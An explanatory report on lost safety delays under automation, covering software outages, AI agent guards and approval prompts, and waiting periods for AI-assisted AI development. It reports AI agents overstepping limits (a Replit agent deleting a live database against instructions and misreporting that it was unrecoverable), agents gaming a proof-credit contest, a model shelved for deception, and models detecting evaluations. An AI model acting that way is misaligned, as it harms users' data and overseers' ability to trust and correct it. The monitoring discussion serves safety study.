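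Zou wants laboratories to screen proposed experiments before running them. Turner also wants controls on who can use the laboratory, records of who authorised the work, and tests of the complete system to check whether its screening recognises experiments it should stop. Turner points out that the paper on AutoDNA doesn't show that a novice could use it for dangerous work. An article in Asia Times expresses more concern about AI in biology generally, and argues that current oversight doesn't adequately cover the risk that AI will make biological weapons easier to develop.

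Like a DNA supplier, a cloud laboratory is well placed to do this screening because it receives the customer's instructions before carrying them out. It also sees what the customer plans to do with the material, which the supplier does not. But judging the purpose of a protocol usually takes an expert, whereas software can compare a DNA sequence with a list. The customer may also be an AI agent, so the laboratory has to trace the request to a person who can answer questions about it. And a company that owns its robots has no outside laboratory to review its plans, just as the owner of a benchtop DNA machine has no supplier to do so.

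When an AI agent runs an experiment, the last objection may come from the AI model itself. According to ynet's *ה-AI חשש לפגוע בעכבר; המדענים נאלצו למצוא מודל אחר* (2026), the American company Exin Therapeutics says that an AI agent chose a gene therapy and injected it into the brain of a live mouse with epilepsy. The first model the company tried, made by Anthropic, had refused to carry out the procedure because it might hurt the animal. The refusal delayed the injection only until the company found another model.

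## Software updates and AI agents acting on live systems

A software company can change millions of computers with a single update. When software came on discs, customers installed a new version over weeks or months, and the cautious ones waited to hear how it had worked for others. A serious fault therefore reached some customers long before the rest. Nobody planned this delay as a safeguard, and automatic updates removed it. But automatic updates also have a large benefit, because they close security holes on the computers of people who would never have got round to updating.

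### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches companies' computers for attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new versions of Falcon in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also sent out small files specifying new kinds of behaviour for Falcon to look for. But it sent these to all customers at once, to keep up with attackers.

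The fault dated from February 2024. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new feature was defined as having 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm as long as the files accepted anything as the 21st value, because Falcon then did not look it up. The company's tests used such files, and so did its first four releases for the feature, in March and April.

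At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a file that required a particular value in the 21st position of a list. An automatic checker passed it because the checker used the same 21-value definition as the file. The list on customers' machines was shorter, so Falcon tried to read past the end of it, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows machines. That is an average of about 109,000 for each minute the update was available. Withdrawing it protected computers that hadn't yet connected, but someone had to repair by hand each one that had already crashed. For any one machine, the point of no return therefore came soon after the update arrived.

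From 19 to 21 July, airlines cancelled more than 7,500 flights to, from or within the United States and delayed 32,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Travel Disruptions and DOT Aviation Consumer Protection Rules* (2024). *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, detected by scanning the hospitals' internet services from outside. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 were directly involved in patient care, such as showing scans or monitoring fetuses. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days.

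External scans can't show whether staff worked around the problem or whether any patient was harmed. But the timing strongly suggests that the CrowdStrike update caused the failures. By one of the study's measures, there were an average of six failures a day in the two weeks before the update and 128 on the day itself.

CrowdStrike gave three reasons for releasing the file without further testing: the feature had passed a stress test in March, the company trusted its checker, and the earlier releases had worked. But none of those releases had used the 21st value, so their success was no evidence of what would happen when one did.

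Five of the root-cause report's six findings concern this fault and others like it. For example, CrowdStrike now counts the values when it builds the program, and Falcon checks the length of the list before reading from it. Any of several such checks would probably have prevented the crash, but somebody would have had to think of it beforehand. The sixth is that the company should release these files in stages too, which also limits the damage from faults that nobody has thought of.

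### How much a staged release saves

Suppose a company sends an update to 1% of its machines, then to 10%, then to half, and then to all of them, waiting two hours after each of the first three steps. If it stops the release as soon as it notices a fault, the damage depends on how long it takes to notice. The last column uses CrowdStrike's 8.5 million machines.

| Time from the start of the release until the company stops it | Share of machines that get the fault | Number of machines |
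|---|---|---|
| Under 2 hours | 1% | 85,000 |
| 2 to 4 hours | 10% | 850,000 |
| 4 to 6 hours | 50% | 4.25 million |
| Over 6 hours | 100% | 8.5 million |

A fault that shows within an hour harms 1% of the machines. If the company shortened each wait to 45 minutes, the same fault would reach 10% before anyone noticed it. The length of the first stage therefore matters as much as its size, and a company that wants faster releases will be tempted to shorten that stage.

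The first stage also has to include machines on which the fault appears. If a fault affects one machine in 10,000, a first stage of 1,000 machines out of 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of including an affected one. CrowdStrike's fault would have been much easier to find this way, because it crashed the Windows machines that received the file. The monitoring system would still have had to treat a loss of contact as a bad sign, since a crashed computer can't send an error report.

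Releasing software in stages can't reveal a fault until something triggers it. CrowdStrike's mismatch went undetected during the staged release of the program itself in February because no file used the 21st value then. Knight Capital's fault went undetected during gradual installation for the same reason.

The main drawback of staging is that most customers wait. In the example above, half the machines get the update only after six hours. That delay could be harmful if the update blocks an attack already under way. CrowdStrike's file was meant to gather data on *possible* new attack techniques, so a wait of a few hours would probably have done its customers very little harm.

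### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and filtering out attacks. On 18 November 2025, an automatic update to its bot-detection system disrupted the network for about two hours and ten minutes. The network failed again on 5 December, this time because of a measure intended as a precaution.

Cloudflare's engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). They needed to let the firewall examine larger requests, and they released that change gradually. During the release they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off through a different system, which sends settings to the whole network within seconds.

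The engineers turned the tool off with a "killswitch", a standard way to disable a malfunctioning rule quickly. Nobody had ever used the killswitch on this type of rule, and doing so exposed an error that had been in the code for years.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | The change went out |
| 08:48 | It had reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident |
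| 09:11 | Engineers reversed the change |
| 09:12 | Traffic returned to normal |

The fault affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the network's web traffic. Cloudflare noticed it within three minutes, but the change had already reached the whole network two minutes earlier. Finding the fault and reversing the change took up nearly all of the 25-minute outage. Most of the outage would have happened even with instant detection, whereas releasing the change to 1% of the network first would have made it a small incident.

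Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan it published two weeks later, identifies the same weakness behind both outages. The company already released software in stages, starting with its own employees and then its free customers, and could reverse a bad release automatically. It hadn't applied these safeguards to configuration, the settings that control how the software behaves. CrowdStrike had made the same distinction, and stressed in its reports that the faulty file was configuration data, not code. A setting can take down a network as easily as a program can, even though the distinction makes sense to programmers. The exemption for a "replacement in kind" at chemical plants carries a similar risk.

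Cloudflare had begun this work after the November outage but hadn't finished it when the December one happened. It aimed to finish by the end of March 2026 and announced completion in May. It now uses a system called Snapstone to release configuration gradually, monitor the effects and undo a bad change. This covers "most cases", so Cloudflare still releases some settings instantly. If a server receives a file it can't read, it should keep using the previous one. That would have helped in November, when an unreadable file stopped traffic the network could have carried without it.

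The company also says that its new coding rules would have stopped both outages, because AI reviewers would have flagged the faulty code before its release. This is plausible but limited evidence for the rules, since Cloudflare wrote some of them after learning what the faults were. The case for staging doesn't depend on having predicted the fault. The benefit of staging will take a long time to measure, though, because outages on this scale are rare even without the new system.

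Staging also moves the risk onto whoever gets an update first. At Cloudflare these are mostly non-paying customers, who may not know they are testing updates for everyone else.

Some of Cloudflare's other safeguards made the outages longer. Staff had to pass security checks to reach the tools they needed, and some of the internal systems they relied on had also failed. In November, some customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare product that was down. The company has since built backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using it in April 2026. A check that usefully delays ordinary changes can also delay repairs unless someone has planned a way around it.

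### Agents with access to live data

Staged release relies on having many copies of a system, so that an update can go to 1% of them first. An AI agent working on a company's only customer database cannot do this. It could test its changes on a copy, if somebody has made one and kept the agent away from the original.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. According to Lemkin's posts at the time, the agent deleted the application's live database although he had told it to make no further changes. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, which turned out to be wrong. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began automatically separating live databases from development databases.

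At many companies a programmer has to ask a colleague to change live data, and the colleague can ask why. Lemkin had replaced that check with an instruction, which the agent could ignore. Replit's remedy keeps the agent from reaching the live database, so preventing a deletion doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

Some of these accidents come from how developers score agents. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls this "compliance bias", an incentive to go ahead without the necessary information or permission. Many benchmarks check only whether the agent reached the right final result. If a task leaves out a record number, an agent that guesses it correctly scores as well as one that looked it up, while an agent that stops to ask may score nothing. The paper cites a case that Microsoft's security testers described, in which a user asks an agent to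 "get rid of" one record and the agent deletes the whole table.

### Why approval prompts wear out

The most common safeguard for agents is the *approval prompt*. The agent proposes an action, such as running a command or sending an email, and waits for the user to approve or reject it. This restores a delay between decision and effect, but the user decides how long it lasts. Because most proposals are fine and work stops until the user responds, the user always has a reason to respond quickly.

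Checking every action carefully takes too long, as with AutoDNA's thousands of robot operations. A user who keeps finding nothing wrong will probably start to skim, as hospital doctors do with drug alerts. The prompt may also leave out important facts, such as whether a command to clear old records will run on a test database or the live one.

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, blame part of the problem on approval prompts that apply to whole categories of action. If every command that changes a file needs approval, the user gets the same prompt whether the agent is writing a temporary note or deleting a home directory.

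Users often respond by approving whole categories of actions in advance. Anthropic's measurements of agent use suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to move from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in. This is a reasonable way to supervise an agent that is slowly going wrong, but it gives little protection against an action that finishes before the user can react.

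### Marking the places to look

A checker with limited attention could use help deciding where to direct it. The MIT and Accenture experiment on moderate friction, mentioned in the first section, tested this on AI-written text. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports that the 140 participants were research staff at Accenture. They had 70 hours to write two company summaries, starting from text produced by ChatGPT.

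MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes three versions of the text. One group saw plain text. A second saw likely errors in orange and a blue list of points the text had left out. The third saw the same orange and blue markings, plus purple highlighting on statements that matched reliable sources.

| Highlighting | Omissions that people caught | Extra time compared with plain text |
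|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | – |
| Likely errors and omissions | 54% | No significant difference |
| Likely errors, omissions and correct statements | 48% | 43% on the first summary, 61% on the second |

The group with plain text also missed more errors than the others, by 31% on the first summary and 10% on the second. Also marking the correct statements made people much slower and didn't help them catch more errors. With fewer than 50 people in each group on average, the difference between 54% and 48% may be due to chance, but both are far above 17%.

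People who had a list of omissions in front of them still caught only about half. Their summaries were 60% to 80% the same as ChatGPT's text, so most of them edited the draft instead of writing their own.

A real tool would probably do worse than the one in the experiment, because people had helped to place the highlights. It would have to find the errors itself, and users might trust whatever it left unmarked. The researchers left some planted errors unhighlighted, which could have tested whether users did so, but they reported no separate result for those errors. Accenture was studying its own product idea, and Chakraborty is its chief responsible AI officer.

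All three groups gave almost the same answer when the researchers asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. Renée Richardson Gosline, who led the work at MIT, told Stackpole in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* that this suggests overconfidence. It also means a company can't find out by asking its reviewers whether they are catching errors.

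### A guard that decides when to ask

Safety Sentry goes further in directing people's attention by trying to show them only the actions that need a decision. It is a small AI model that labels each action an agent proposes as one to execute, ask the user about or refuse. Most earlier guards had only two labels, safe and unsafe, so they couldn't distinguish an action that is wrong for anyone from one that is fine if the user really wants it.

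The guard works out a probability for each of the three choices. If refusing is the most likely, it refuses. Otherwise it compares the other two:

share for executing = P(execute) ÷ (P(execute) + P(ask))

The agent goes ahead if this share reaches a threshold that the operator sets. For example, if the guard gives 60% to executing, 20% to asking and 20% to refusing, the share is 0.75. The agent would go ahead at a threshold of 0.68, which the researchers used for their main test. For a password store, their results favoured a threshold of 0.78, so the agent would ask before taking the same action. For a system that handles support tickets, they favoured 0.38.

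The researchers trained the guard on actions that agents had taken in real office software filled with invented data, and on examples from other safety tests. They then tested it on 1,436 further actions.

| | Correct choice | Asked when it should have executed | Executed when it should have asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, the best general model | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
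| Safety Sentry, on an email service it hadn't trained on | 85.4% | 16.5% | 7.7% |

The comparison is biased towards Safety Sentry, which was trained on thousands of examples with the researchers' own labels, while the general models were not. On the email test, which is fairer, its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 shrank to about 4.5 percentage points. Whether to ask is also partly a matter of opinion. Two language models wrote the labels, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. They report 92% human agreement with the final labels, so a score much above 91% might not mean much.

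In the test, asking was the right choice in about a third of cases. That share is likely to be far smaller in ordinary work, so a larger share of the guard's questions would be unnecessary. If an agent took 1,000 actions and 10 of them needed a question, then at the error rates in the first row of the table, the guard would ask about roughly 50 of the 990 routine actions and, in about half of such runs, let through one of the 10. The user would see about 60 questions, of which about one in six would be necessary. At the rates for the unfamiliar email service, there would be about 170 questions, of which only one in 19 would be necessary. That is still far better than asking about every action, but people may stop reading the questions.

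The guard can also consider what a user has said before. A cautious user may want to confirm every permanent change, while another has already approved a weekly clean-up. Adding a preference that changed the right answer lowered Safety Sentry's accuracy only from 88.4% to 87.0%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.7's from 72.5% to 56.5%. Each check takes 1.57 seconds and the agent's own step takes 3.75 seconds, so the checks would noticeably slow an agent working at full speed.

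### Rules that sit outside the agent

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian rely less on a model's judgement. They want an agent to stop when it lacks something that the next action needs, and to name what is missing. A program between the agent and its tools runs three checks before each action:

1. It confirms that the request contains every required detail. If a manager writes "give Sarah a bonus", the payroll tool still needs to know which Sarah, how much and why.
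2. It confirms that the system is in the state the agent believes it to be in, and looks up to five times, half a second apart.
3. If the action is a serious commitment, a separate AI model reads the conversation and decides whether the user has clearly approved it.

The second check adds a delay of a few seconds and catches errors because the program looks for new evidence each time instead of just waiting.

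They tested seven AI models on 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and server maintenance. In the 120 hazardous tasks the right response was to stop, and in the 24 safe tasks the user had supplied everything needed. Each model worked with no special policy, then with written instructions to be careful, and then with the outside checks. The table shows results for four of the seven models. The first figure in each cell is the share of hazardous tasks on which the agent stopped, and the second is the share of safe tasks it completed.

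| Model | No policy | Written instructions | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

The effect of written instructions was hard to predict. With them, GPT-4o stopped on many more hazardous tasks but completed only one of the 24 safe ones, because it kept asking for approval that the user had already given. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped on more hazardous tasks and also completed more safe ones. A company that relied on instructions would have to test them again whenever it changed models.

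With the outside checks, all seven models stopped on 87.5% to 91% of the hazardous tasks and completed 75% to 92% of the safe ones. The paper attributes the upper limit on the stopping rate to tasks where the agent declined without trying to use a tool, so the checks never ran. Some of the apparent failures may therefore have been harmless. There were only 24 safe tasks, so each one changes the completion rate by four percentage points, and the differences between models deserve little weight.

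The results of the two designs aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and labels differ. For the outside checks, someone has to write down which details each tool requires and whether it needs approval. That is manageable for a dozen payroll operations but a serious burden for hundreds of different services. The benefit is that an operator can read the rules and know in advance that no payment will go out without an amount. Safety Sentry can judge unlisted actions, but nobody can predict its decisions with certainty. An operator could use fixed rules for the few actions that would be disastrous and leave the rest to a guard like Safety Sentry.

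Neither test included real users answering the questions. Most of the benefit of both designs depends on the assumption that people who get fewer questions will read them more carefully, which seems likely.

### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

Even a good guard will let some wrong actions through, so people also need a way to step in afterwards. *Interruptibility* means that the people in charge can pause, redirect or shut down an agent, or reverse what it has done, whenever they need to, and that the agent can't disable these controls. The last condition is a reason to build the controls into the system around the agent, so that an operator can, for example, cancel the agent's database password without its cooperation.

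The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to let a person interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. But stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's files may leave half of them in each place. An operator who could instead slow the agent down or block one of its tools would have less reason to hesitate. Knight Capital's staff hesitated partly because disconnecting everything was their only quick option.

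Stopping an agent also doesn't undo the actions it has already taken. If an agent deletes 1,000 records a second and the user stops it after 30 seconds, it has already deleted 30,000. But if "delete" only hides a record, and the database erases hidden records a week later, the user has a week to recover them. This restores the delay before a deletion becomes permanent. It takes some extra storage space, but the agent works just as fast and nobody has to wait.

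It works for data that stays inside the company's own systems. A payment or an email to a customer leaves those systems at once, so a person or program has to check it first.

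## Waiting periods in AI-assisted AI development

AI companies use agents like these to build their next models. If an agent deletes a customer's records, it damages one database. An agent that helps build its successor could pass on a fault that would remain in the new model even after the old one was switched off.

Building a model means writing code, running experiments, training the model and testing it. When people did nearly all of this themselves, each new model took many months. They used the current model during that time, so they could discover problems in its behavior before they finished the next one. This delay was incidental, and AI is now shortening it by doing more of the work.

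### How far the loop has closed

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's engineers came to delegate coding to AI. Until 2023 they wrote their own code. Then they copied short pieces from chatbots, and now they hand over hours of work to agents, which can delegate to other agents. By May 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

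Models also run experiments faster than people do. In one test that Anthropic repeats for each release, the new model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. People still chose the goal and the measure of success.

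Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it. A Claude reviewer already checks proposed changes, and the company calculates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

Some less formal checks are disappearing too. One employee recalled that colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help getting a script to run, and now ask Claude because it is faster. Those favours also let a second person see the work. Another comment describes the same problem that Bainbridge's plant operators had. On days when everything breaks, the writer realises that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

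In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), none of the work was fully autonomous. Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its July records, Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI had done. The figure therefore depends on how well one Claude model judges another's role.

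Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google and Anthropic counted different things, so the same change might count towards both Google's 88% and Anthropic's 26% if a person steers it with one sentence and an AI system does the rest.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. It concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of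 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Some acceleration seems likely, but outsiders can't check how much.

### Three waits

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed a law and announced steps Anthropic was taking on its own, and three of these measures are waiting periods.

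| Length | What has to wait | What should happen meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, adopted as an experiment | Using a new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable | The new model stays out of that research, which continues without it |
| At least six weeks, from November to January | Pretraining Anthropic's next model | Staff improve security and alignment |
| Perhaps 60 to 90 days, proposed as law | Using a much more capable model to improve future frontier models | The same as in the 14-day wait, and a government agency can extend the time |

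A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Alignment is the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend.

Anthropic's commitment, quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), forbids one use of a new model for 14 days and includes no test that the model must pass before the wait ends. The wait is mainly meant to keep a new model from starting work on its successor at once, because a loop in which each model quickly builds a better one could get out of control. Amodei may lengthen the wait later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

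The six-week delay works more like a checkpoint, since Anthropic says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment in January. One aim is to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run it. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The company used the delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious.

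A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement, but evaluators working inside the company could, and Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators at every frontier company.

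The proposed law would apply its waiting period only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", much as the FDA sets longer waits for riskier changes to a drug. A waiting period alone does not ensure that anyone inspects the model, but the law would also require companies to assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and to submit the model to outside testing.

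Both the 14-day wait and the legal one depend on somebody deciding which models they apply to. A company that improves its model a little every week might never reach the threshold, just as a chemical plant can avoid review by calling each new part a replacement in kind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure, which makes it easier for a company to argue that a new model isn't much better than the last.

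In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This request is more basic than a specific waiting period, because the exact length of a wait hardly matters without some way to check that other companies and countries are keeping to it.

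### A release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026. OpenAI shelved the model because its results in alignment tests fell short of the company's standards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

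This is good evidence that tests can find serious faults and that a company will sometimes act on them even when doing so hurts the company. Two weeks of waiting without a test probably wouldn't have stopped the release. But one case can't show how many faults such tests miss, because missed faults don't appear in the results.

A check before release may also come too late to interrupt the loop. A company can use a model internally before releasing it, and by the time release tests end, the model may have written much of the code for its successor. The 14-day wait applies to this internal use.

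### Calendar time and inspection time

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

A six-week delay to pretraining can set Anthropic's research back by only a few days because the research continues during the delay. When pretraining starts in January, it will use six more weeks of improvements in method, so the model will arrive later but will also be better. The main loss is the help that the new model would have given researchers during those six weeks. If it would have made them 6% faster, six weeks without it would set them back about two and a half days (42 × 0.06). The project's estimate uses a much more detailed calculation,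 but this one shows why the setback can be so small.

A 14-day wait can have more effect than a single six-week delay because it applies to every new frontier model and interrupts the loop directly. If a later model doubled the speed of research, keeping it out of use for 14 days would set progress back about a week each time. The table gives the project's median estimates for waiting periods that remain in force throughout the period of rapid progress.

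| Wait for each new model | Postpones full automation of AI research by | Postpones automation of nearly all white-collar work by |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are very uncertain. Lifland assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. A law that covered only large improvements would have less effect.

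The estimates measure *calendar time*, meaning how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. Governments could use that time to pass laws, and researchers could use it to find better ways of controlling AI. *Inspection time* is the time people have to examine a particular model, or the systems around it, before the next step. The training delay adds very little calendar time but gives Anthropic's staff six weeks to work on security and alignment. If they use those weeks to fix a fault that would otherwise have passed to the next model, the delay is worthwhile even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two days.

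A limit on the computing power that companies may use for research, which the AI Futures Project favours, could delay AI development by many months without requiring anyone to examine anything in that time. Häggström objects that the 14-day wait adds too little time. He calculates that even if six more generations of Claude separate us from a catastrophe, and no progress happens during the waits, the waits add up to 84 days. That is a fair objection to a measure meant to slow AI down, but it doesn't show whether two weeks is long enough to find a fault.

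### Rivals, regulation and lost benefits

The most common objection to waiting is that rivals won't wait. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be nearly half its lead. But if the AI Futures Project is right that the delay postpones new capabilities by only two or three days, Anthropic would lose only about that much of its lead in capabilities. It might still lose sales while customers wait for its next product. Competition is a stronger reason against waits long enough to slow research substantially.

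Anthropic chose a 14-day waiting period for itself while recommending 60 to 90 days for everyone. Häggström thinks that a company that might be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. Roger Dearnaley, in a comment on StanislavKrym's post, argues against one company stopping on its own. If things have about an 80% chance of going well when the more careful company gets there first, but only 60% when a rival does, the careful company makes the world less safe by dropping out. The percentages are only an illustration, and the argument assumes that stopping wouldn't persuade anyone else to stop. It also applies less strongly to a wait than to a halt, since a company that waits 60 days may still be ahead afterward.

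A law could make American companies wait together, but it wouldn't bind Chinese ones. Amodei's reply, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Their disagreement is largely about how hard alignment is. A domestic wait could be long enough if alignment takes a few months of careful work on each model, but none of these waits would be nearly long enough if it takes many years.

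David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", accusing Anthropic of seeking rules that suit itself, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is plausible for the plan's risk assessments and outside evaluators, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. It is less plausible for the waiting period, because the company with the best model has the most to lose from not using it, and its competitors can catch up in the meantime. A company that only wanted protection would also be unlikely to ask, as Amodei does, that states be free to pass stricter laws and that companies remain open to lawsuits even when they comply with the new rules.

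Waiting can also delay useful inventions. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But the 14-day wait doesn't stop medical researchers from using the new model. Patients would lose out only because subsequent models would arrive a few weeks later, by the AI Futures Project's estimates. This is a real loss for anyone who dies in those weeks, so waiting is justified only if it prevents something worse.

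### What people can find before the wait ends

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day or 14-day one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review took longer than 11 weeks to appear. METR published it on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. A company that starts using a new model after two weeks would get little use from an early warning that takes 16 weeks to confirm.

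A longer delay also helps less if few people are looking. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of its agents' work each week for closer review, and people read about 50 of them. At that rate, they would read 100 in 14 days and about 640 in 90. Six or seven times as many people could read 640 in 14 days. Software selects the 50 by ranking the records by urgency, so reading more would help most if that ranking is often wrong.

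Some faults develop too fast for people to catch by reading reports. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers put 100 AI agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that did not prove anything, and others copied it. Some agents reported the cheating, and one sent the organisers a fix. People read the complaints only after the contest had collapsed, about half an hour after the first agent found the trick. Once the agents had started, only an automatic check could have stopped them in time.

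Anthropic has such a check for its own agents. In August the check examined more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000 of them, about one in 47,000, before the agent could act. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions it let through.

Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a British government test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suspicion doesn't prove that a model behaves differently, and any faults it shows while suspecting a test are still useful evidence. But its good behaviour is less reassuring, because it might behave worse when it thinks the consequences are real.

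Suppose that a new model has ten serious faults, four of which never appear when the model detects signs of a test, and that testers take 20 days on average to find each of the other six. By the formula for the catch rate, they would find about three faults in 14 days and nearly six in 90, but never more than six however long they waited. If more realistic tests also revealed two of the hidden faults, testers would find about four in the same 14 days. In this example, a longer wait is well worthwhile, but beyond 90 days nearly all the remaining gains come from better tests.

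A strict waiting period would postpone the most realistic test of a new model, which is real work, along with the risk. Anthropic's commitment rules out only research on making models more capable, so during the 14 days its staff could give a new model other real jobs, such as fixing security faults, and watch what it does. They would have to watch closely, because a model with harmful goals could do a lot of damage in those jobs.

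## When a delay catches errors and when it does harm

A fourteen-day wait would be absurd for a share trade, but it isn't much longer than a DNA supplier may take to deliver an order. The table compares the seven settings, and its last column gives a rough judgement of the evidence.

| Setting | Gap before and after automation | Who could notice an error | What could stop the action | Can anyone undo it? | What replaced the lost delay | Evidence |
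|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock markets | Minutes; now a fraction of a second | Brokers and clerks | A call back to the customer | Rarely, though exchanges annul absurd trades | Order limits, price bands, halts | Detailed on accidents, disputed on halts |
| Factories | Days for a new pipe, then and now; seconds for a setting that software controls | Engineers and operators | Refusing approval | Not after an explosion | Written approval, limits on software | Many accident reports, no catch rate |
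| Hospitals | Often hours from order to dose; now usually less | Doctor, clerk, pharmacist, nurse | Cancelling the order | Only before the dose | Warnings, retyping, photographs | The best: a large randomised trial and millions of logged orders |
| DNA synthesis | A week or two by post; no wait to start on a benchtop machine | The supplier's staff | Refusing the order | Not reliably after delivery | Screening built into the machine | Weak, with no known attacks to count |
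| Laboratories | Hours or days of handwork; now loops that run overnight | Technicians and colleagues | Stopping work at the bench | Materials are lost, but people can repeat the work | Checks on plans, approved limits | A few trials, each in one laboratory |
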